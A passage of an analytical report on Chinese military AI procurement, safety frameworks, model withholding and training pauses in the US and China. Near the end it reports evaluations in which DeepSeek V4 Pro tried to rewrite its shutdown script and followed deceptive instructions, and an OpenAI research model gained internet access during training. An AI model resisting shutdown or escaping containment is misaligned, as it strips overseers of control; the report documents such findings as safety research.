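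Most of the private suppliers are small and specialized, and two thirds of them were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts for work such as speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners included iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete military drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. State groups had previously supplied nearly all such systems.

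None of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile develops any of China's leading frontier models. Products from the large technology companies often reach the PLA through intermediaries. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a private company that builds its computing equipment mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips.

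Public notices are an incomplete and probably skewed record because they omit classified contracts. The notices that list prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA uses public requests partly to find newcomers, and established state groups are better placed to get secret work, so the private share of all military AI is likely lower than the table suggests. Ownership is also uncertain, because a company that reports no state owner may still have one.

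The notices also provide only weak evidence of growth. The number of awards rose by about 20% from the last eight months of 2023 to the same months of 2024. An earlier study by CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but the totals can't be compared directly because the two studies used different samples and definitions.

### Military use of DeepSeek, Qwen and other open models

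The PLA asks for Chinese open-weight models by name. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The PLA has since asked for a wider range of models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China examined PLA purchasing records for their joint report of November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a project from May that named four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax) and required all of them to run on an internal military network without internet access.

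The intended uses range from office work to combat. One unit wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek-based systems to analyze flight paths, command groups of unmanned vehicles and support "psychological attack". In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range (a network for practicing hacking and defense) that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

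These documents record what the PLA wanted to buy. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the records it reviewed, and the Taipei Times (2025) notes that patents do not necessarily describe working technology. There is some evidence of use, however. A senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. Some PLA researchers at an army academy have also published doubts, writing that the R1 model was too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

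The developer of an open-weight model may never know who runs it, so military use of the model does not show that the developer cooperated. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States and told House investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. A PLA unit can also run an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer.

The PLA also uses American models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA's intelligence work has very likely drawn on models from Meta and OpenAI. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These findings are poor evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic works for the PLA,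 and a tender that names DeepSeek is not much better evidence that DeepSeek does.

American officials say they have evidence beyond procurement tenders. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but gave few details. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China has described DeepSeek as "now integrated" into PLA systems, which could be true even if the company did not help.

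In the most specific claim, the House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not report what the visitors discussed. If the account is right, these people had more contact with Zhipu than they would need to download a model, though the account doesn't show whether Zhipu agreed to anything.

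### How the state can compel a company

American officials most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. The Federalist (2025), a conservative magazine, quotes the Department of Homeland Security's view that the law "compels all PRC firms and entities" to assist the state. Article 7 does require organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, including military ones, request that help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted.

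The law covers intelligence work, however, not military supply in general. It would plausibly apply if a PLA cyber espionage unit asked Zhipu for help, but not if an army brigade wanted translation software. Article 8 also requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not authorize the state to make the company plant back doors in its equipment. Critics replied that such limits mean little when the courts answer to the Communist Party. The critics are more persuasive, since a company would need a court willing to rule against the security services to enforce those limits.

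The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the Chinese state requisition civilian resources and direct production in wartime. The US government has comparable powers under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

The state can also influence companies without a formal order. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate inside them. Developers of public chatbots must register with the internet regulator before launch, and companies need security clearance to do classified work. The PLA can also exclude suppliers, as it did when it barred 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

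Some of the state's influence over companies comes from ownership and funding. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese AI developers are running heavy losses while supported by state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. Developers that rely on this support have a reason to help the state without being asked.

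Companies also know the risk of annoying the authorities. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulation. The state is not known to have used any of these powers to force an AI developer into military work, but such an order would probably be secret.

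### Whether any company has refused

No Chinese frontier developer is known to have publicly turned down PLA work or fought the government over its terms, as Anthropic did in the United States. But some Chinese companies have made general promises. In October 2022 the robot maker Unitree publicly pledged with Boston Dynamics and four other companies not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. The drone maker DJI says it does not make military products, and in April 2022 it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine.

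DeepSeek's license terms once went further. The license it wrote in 2023, and still used for the first version of V3 in December 2024, forbade "military use in any way". In January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT license, a standard open-source license with no limits on use. There is no sign that DeepSeek ever tried to enforce the earlier ban against the PLA, or that it dropped the ban because of military pressure. It may have switched simply because the MIT license is popular with developers everywhere.

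These promises have not kept the products out of military hands. PLA soldiers displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, and Unitree said it did not sell to the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick have seen procurement requests for Unitree robot dogs and DJI drones. A reseller can supply either, so the PLA could still get Unitree's robot dogs even if the company's statement is accurate.

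The lack of public refusals is weak evidence that Chinese companies cannot refuse. A company that doesn't want PLA work can choose not to bid, and nobody outside would notice. The PLA may never have asked some developers for help, because it can download their models. Other companies may want the business. But the lack of public refusals does suggest that refusing openly would be risky. A Chinese executive who criticized military surveillance as Amodei did would be challenging the Party, with no independent court to turn to.

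Chinese companies have a commercial reason to avoid working with the PLA, because those with military links can lose access to American investors, customers and chips. This also gives them an incentive to deny such links, whether or not the links exist.

### The Pentagon's list and the companies' denials

The Pentagon publishes a list of what it calls Chinese military companies, under Section 1260H of a defense law. Congress asked for the list in 2021 and defined the category broadly, to include both companies that China's military or security forces control and companies that the Pentagon believes have contributed to China's defense industrial base. The current list has 188 entries, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD, Unitree and others.

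Being on the list bars a company from Pentagon contracts but does not bring direct sanctions. From 2027, the restrictions are also due to cover a listed company's products when the Pentagon buys them through other suppliers. Alibaba says it is losing backers in the United States because of the label.

The Pentagon bases its case against Alibaba on affiliations. It says the company has ties to the agency that oversees state-owned enterprises and contributes to the defense industry through its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba replies that it has an independent board, no military license and no relationship with the state-enterprise agency. It also argues that the ministry is its regulator, not an affiliate, because every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry's rules.

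Alibaba's objection to the published grounds is strong, because being regulated by a ministry is weak evidence that a company works for the armed forces. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a more serious accusation, made in a White House memo, that Alibaba gave the PLA customer data and helped it with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify this, and Alibaba and the Chinese embassy denied it.

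Alibaba sued the US defense department in June 2026 over its 1260H label as a Chinese military company. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Alibaba is not a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Baidu, BYD and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec have also rejected the label, and WuXi AppTec has sued too. Beijing protested and, on June 22, announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies. It has long argued that many countries, including the United States, combine civilian and military technology.

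So far Alibaba has won relief only from a related law, which barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company that lobbies for a listed firm. Alibaba lost dozens of lobbyists as a result. After temporary relief in July, a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government on October 26 to stop enforcing the ban in Alibaba's case, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order did not remove Alibaba from the list.

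Earlier court challenges have had mixed results. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block its designation under a previous version of the law, and the Pentagon dropped the designation. The drone maker DJI lost in September 2025 and has appealed. The judge found that DJI's state recognition as a technology center and the military usefulness of its drones were enough to justify its designation, though he did not accept that the Communist Party controlled the company. Under that reasoning, a company can be a "Chinese military company" without having agreed to work for the military.

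The list also omits many actual suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data faced no US sanctions. Hundreds of smaller organizations with PLA contracts can still buy American technology, while Washington has listed some of China's best-known consumer brands.

### China's stated policy on military AI

Chinese documents for domestic readers call for the military to adopt AI rapidly. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and defense equipment, and for civilian advances to move quickly into military use. The 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In his 2022 report to the Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

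China's diplomatic papers put more weight on restraint. In a position paper for a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, China said that humans should keep control of weapons systems and that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI.

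China has also said it supports banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers from 2018 and 2022, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of target or circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. This definition excludes any weapon that a commander could switch off. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers far more weapons but regulates them rather than banning them.

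China has published no equivalent of that directive, so outsiders do not know who in the PLA must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass. Some PLA researchers who favor using DeepSeek also want oversight that preserves human authority. This suggests that the diplomatic language has some support inside the military, though it does not show that commanders follow it.

### How the two systems compare

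An American company can refuse openly, when it writes its usage policy or negotiates a contract. The government can then punish it, as the Anthropic case shows, but the company can sue, and one of the two courts ruled in Anthropic's favor. A Chinese company has its best chance to refuse earlier, by quietly not bidding. If the state insists, no court or legislature can realistically overrule the Party. Chinese companies can still challenge the US government in American courts, and Alibaba is suing the Pentagon in the same federal district where Anthropic won.

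The difference is smaller for open-weight models, because a developer in either country that publishes its weights can no longer withhold them from the military.

Outsiders can see more of the American system because its disputes produce court records, leaked memos and employee petitions, though these don't show what a model does on a classified network. Researchers studying China depend mainly on tenders, patents and academic papers, and their access to the companies is shrinking. In July 2026, several Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their findings.

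## Limits that companies set on their own models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control who uses them, so it has to set its limits beforehand. A company can withdraw a closed model, but not releasing it in the first place is easier than taking it away from paying customers. Most leading developers have therefore written down what they will do if tests show that a model is dangerous. In 2026 several companies also withheld models, paused training or deliberately made a model worse at hacking.

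### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published plan that specifies which safeguards are required when testing finds dangerous abilities in a model. The thresholds below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's plan, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so some details may change. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on December 3, 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

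A developer first names the abilities that worry it most. OpenAI tracks three: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. DeepSeek also lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and now handles it mainly through its usage policies.

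Next, the developer sets thresholds. OpenAI defines them by what a model could do in the world, and DeepSeek by how a model compares with its competitors. For cyberattacks they look like this:

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "High": the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "L2": the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, but not the leading closed ones |
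| What follows | Safeguards before release | Red-line analysis, safeguards and committee approval before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
| Upper threshold | "Critical": the model can attack many well-defended systems through unknown flaws, without human help | "L3": the model can "meet or exceed frontier-model levels in the relevant field" |
| What follows | Safeguards during development as well | No publication of weights unless the remaining risk is safely below a red line |

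The wording for L3 comes from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek rates each risk separately, because a model with average scores overall could still be unusually good at hacking. Models below L2 are L1, and DeepSeek can publish them after its standard safety assessment.

The developer then tests the model to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Testers get tools and many attempts, and they often turn off the model's safeguards. DeepSeek plans to test every open-weight candidate without the filters used in its web service, because those filters do not come with the downloaded weights. It will test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different risk from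 one that deceives them unprompted.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse requests, block dangerous requests, check who its customers are and protect the weights from theft. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on safeguards trained into the weights, which users can get around on their own machines, as CAISI noted in its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

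Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee of at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, product and other teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. If the committee finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. At both companies, the people who decide work for the company that would profit from the release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will strictly enforce rules like these when they conflict with commercial interests.

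Frameworks can also apply before and after a model's release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tracked changes to one framework that includes both monitoring after launch and reports on the risks of internal use. Internal use matters because a developer's staff may work with a powerful model for months before any customer sees it.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

If one developer holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one, the first may lose customers without making anyone safer. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the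 rival's.

GLM-5.3 may already be the kind of release OpenAI's clause was meant to cover. It is about as good at building attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, and its safeguards are easy to get around. OpenAI could confirm this itself, because the weights are public. The company has not announced that it is using the clause.

Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities, but from October 2024 a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises a delay mainly if Anthropic is in the lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI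 companies on safety, has criticized such changes. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes the recommendation to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

DeepSeek doesn't need a separate clause, because its thresholds rise whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. A DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 would be L1 for cyberattacks, so DeepSeek could publish it without asking the ethics committee. A reasonable argument for this is that attackers who can already download GLM-5.3 would gain little from a weaker model.

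However, the argument does not work for a series of releases that are each slightly stronger than the last. To address this, DeepSeek compares L2 and L3 models with red lines that stay fixed when competitors advance. It takes the categories from a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how close a model came to a red line.

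### The Seoul and Chinese pledges

Companies in both countries have also made joint promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an effort led by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

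In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, the only one that had also signed in Seoul. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort with CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer thinks the ministry's support gives the commitments extra weight, since earlier pledges from the alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

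The Seoul and Chinese texts have a lot in common, including some identical wording. Both sets of companies promised to attack their own models in search of severe risks (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to make specific people or teams responsible for safety. Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below them. The Chinese companies made no equivalent promise, though they went further on data security and safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that Beijing, which wanted AI to help the economy, may have seen red lines as too restrictive. DeepSeek published its own release thresholds two years after signing.

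Neither pledge provides for inspections, penalties or a common threshold. A company that signed the Seoul pledge can therefore keep it by setting a threshold its models are unlikely to reach soon.

Later checks found uneven compliance. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Most of the large American signatories did, but Zhipu did not. That December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind substantially ahead of xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had major gaps in their risk disclosures and frameworks. Two of those five companies are American, so nationality explains only part of the difference. By July 2026, Meta had published a more detailed framework, and the institute considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers.

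CAICT runs its own safety tests with the industry alliance but does not name most of the models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes one result, in which the rate of harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200% under attack. Readers cannot tell whose model it was or whether its developer had signed the pledge.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

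Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, which had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company did give the model to some defenders through Project Glasswing, so they had time to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By July the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

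None of those organizations was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies that use the same software could still install the fixes, but they could not search their own systems with Mythos and would have had to wait for a similarly capable public model.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Fable has been on general sale since then, apart from a short interruption after a government order. Anthropic still restricts access to the less guarded Mythos models, but since November, organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research have been able to apply for the latest one, Claude Mythos 5.2.

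The decision kept Anthropic from selling its best model to the public for nine weeks. Anthropic also offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in free use, though some of them may become paying customers. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI similarly offered a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for cybersecurity only to vetted defenders. Zhipu did not follow their example and published GLM-5.3 in August.

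### OpenAI and Anthropic slow their training

OpenAI paused some of its work on models twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI paused only briefly in September, but it changed how it trains models in response to the incident. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the changes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop the output of a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence, and reviews a model before staff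 may use it and again before release.

On November 30, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that more than 100 technical employees will move to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the decision, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment.

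Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). AI systems that speed up AI research could make progress hard to control, and the wait gives staff some time to find problems before a model influences its successors. Two weeks is short, though, given that OpenAI paused for 11 days in September after a single incident.

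### Staged and reduced releases in China

Chinese developers have mostly limited what they release rather than how fast they train. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes several examples from the second half of 2026. Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in stages, Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model while keeping a more powerful version closed.

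Zhipu set the weakest limit, a staged release of GLM-5.3. A staged release gives selected users time to report problems before everyone gets the model, but any protection ends once the last stage is complete. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and its weights were available to anyone well before the middle of September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had covered the staged release by September 10.

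Moonshot's approach should last longer than trained refusals, because training away a refusal is easier than teaching a model a skill it never learned well, which takes expertise, data and compute. Tencent similarly limited the cybersecurity material in the training data for its Hy4 model (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). The approach also makes the model less useful to defenders. Hacking skill is hard to remove completely from a model that is good at programming, since the two overlap.

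The reduction did not cost Moonshot its overall lead among open models on the general index that Raschka used.

Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship model closed is the most restrictive of these, because outsiders cannot download the model and remove its safeguards. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, since it sells access to its models through its cloud business and a closed flagship gives customers a reason to pay.

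### What Chinese developers disclose about safety

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published the broadest count of Chinese safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models (1.1%) had such a result by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

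These figures cover only what companies publish, so they can miss tests that were kept private. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. DIGITIMES cited experts who said Chinese companies keep such results private because the authorities watch AI risks closely and bad news could damage market confidence. American companies, by contrast, can use risk reports to help raise money.

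The 3.6% figure also counts every release equally, though many of the 857 were probably small models or minor variants that pose little danger. The published results include no matching count for American companies, so they cannot show how much worse the Chinese record is. The Future of Life Institute's grades are a better comparison. They place most of the Chinese developers graded behind the three American leaders but close to Meta and xAI.

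Disclosure improved soon after the period SemiAnalysis studied. In November, Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4 that included tests of frontier risks by independent outsiders, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. However, Tencent had published the weights of a preview version on August 28, more than two months before it released the card for the finished model (Tencent, 2026). When it launched the finished model on November 4, it promised the card "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026).

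DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test the August version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. These are good terms for a paid evaluation. But Concordia also helped write the framework that DeepSeek uses for its red-line categories, so a second tester with no part in that work would be a useful check.

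An external evaluation found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, and that it was much safer than the April version, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026). But in one test it tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that it did so 40% of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12% of the time with them. The higher figure applies to people who run the downloaded weights, because they do not have those filters. A Chinese safety group had reported similar problems a month earlier, including a tendency to follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

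DeepSeek paid for a report whose unflattering results it had no right to change, which suggests a real shift. But one test of one model does not show that the company will do the same before its next release. The new policy does require DeepSeek to state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it chose to publish.

### Whether competition with China prevents a slowdown

American companies and politicians often argue that a developer cannot slow down because a Chinese competitor would take its place. Thorbecke calls this America's favorite "but-China" argument. The limits that companies set on their own models in 2026 provide a partial test of it.

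| Limit | How long it lasted | Known cost | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Nine weeks until a guarded version went on sale; access limits continue | Lost sales and up to $100 million in free use | OpenAI partly; Zhipu published a comparable model after four months |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks | Not disclosed | No announced pause |
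| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Not disclosed | Anthropic announced a delay two months later, for its own reasons |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | At least six weeks, still in progress | More than 100 staff moved to other work | Too early to tell |
| Zhipu stages GLM-5.3 | A few weeks at most | Probably small | Not clear |
| Moonshot weakens Kimi's cyber skills | Lasting, for this version | No loss of its overall lead among open models | Tencent took a similar step |
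| Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed | Still in force | Unknown | Most Chinese rivals still publish weights |

The claim is wrong as a general rule, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down and American models are still ahead. Their pauses were short compared with the American lead, which is estimated at roughly three to seven months. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was about an eighth of the three-month estimate. Anthropic's six-week pause is nearly half of that estimate, or about a fifth of the seven-month one.

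A company that limits its own models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by roughly the length of its lead. In June, while Washington was debating the release of Anthropic's new models, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Two months later, GLM-5.3 ended much of the protection that Anthropic had gained by withholding Mythos. The delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, as the Glasswing members did.

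These cases probably make restraint look easier than it usually is, since companies choose limits they can withstand. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A developer with less money might not survive missing a generation of models. No company has tried a pause of six months or a year, the case in which the argument about China would matter most.

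Amodei's position falls between the two sides. He rejects a full stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he thinks developers should slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. He wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

An American company that pauses for a few weeks is more likely to be overtaken by another American company than by a Chinese one. If the best Chinese models are at least three months behind, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic during a six-week delay, long before DeepSeek or Moonshot could. A rule that bound every American developer would remove this domestic pressure without any agreement from Beijing, but Chinese companies could still catch up during a longer pause.

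Chinese developers have shown they will weaken or withhold a model, but none has announced a pause in training. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. But while his company is trying to catch up, it has little commercial reason to pause first.

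## How governments bring companies into rule-making

A company can lift a limit it has set on its own models, and its rivals can ignore that limit. Governments can make a limit last and apply it to everyone, but they usually know less than developers about what the models can do. The US and Chinese governments therefore both involve companies in writing the rules, through instruments that range from advisory boards to laws with penalties. An instrument's legal strength is a poor guide to its practical effect. In 2026, for example, American developers went along with government requests although no statute required them to.

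### Advisory boards and voluntary pledges

Advisory boards are the weakest instrument, because officials can ignore the advice and members can leave without penalty. The Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to hear from people outside the traditional defense industry. Its first chair was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Later members included executives from Google and Facebook.

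The Defense Innovation Board drafted the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. It spent 15 months consulting engineers, lawyers, officers and the public, and the Pentagon adopted a revised version in February 2020. Under the five principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The board had asked the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias, but the Pentagon committed only to "minimize" it.

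The Pentagon gained principles that engineers were more likely to accept, soon after Google's staff pressured the company into leaving Project Maven. But the principles are only department policy. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth accepted the risk of imperfect alignment in exchange for speed, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of reliability.

Schmidt also owned a large stake in Alphabet while he advised one of its potential customers. Federal law deals with such conflicts partly by requiring advisory committees to have a balanced membership, hold open meetings and keep public minutes. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including people from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels, an arrangement those rules probably do not cover.

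Chinese leaders also consult executives, but less openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's draft annual work report. State media named some of the guests but gave little detail about what they advised.

A voluntary pledge requires more of a company, because the company must make a public promise. In July 2023 seven American developers promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release. The government got a commitment without passing a law, and the companies helped choose the wording. A company that declines to sign risks little more than bad publicity.

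Pledges can still lead to binding rules. Three months after the White House pledge, President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California later put the same threshold into law. Pledges have also led to binding rules in China, so a company that helps write a pledge there may be helping to write a later rule.

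### Testing agreements and the June 2026 executive order

Under a testing agreement, a developer gives government specialists access to a model, often before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such federal agreements with the body now called CAISI in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards, so testers can see what the underlying models can do.

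The developer provides the model and some staff time. In return, people with security clearances test the model, and they may know things about weapons and classified networks that the developer's own employees don't. The government learns about a dangerous ability before the public has access to it. A developer that refuses to sign an agreement faces no formal consequences.

Trump extended this approach on June 2, 2026, when he signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order concerned mainly with cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

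1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with priority for protecting critical infrastructure.

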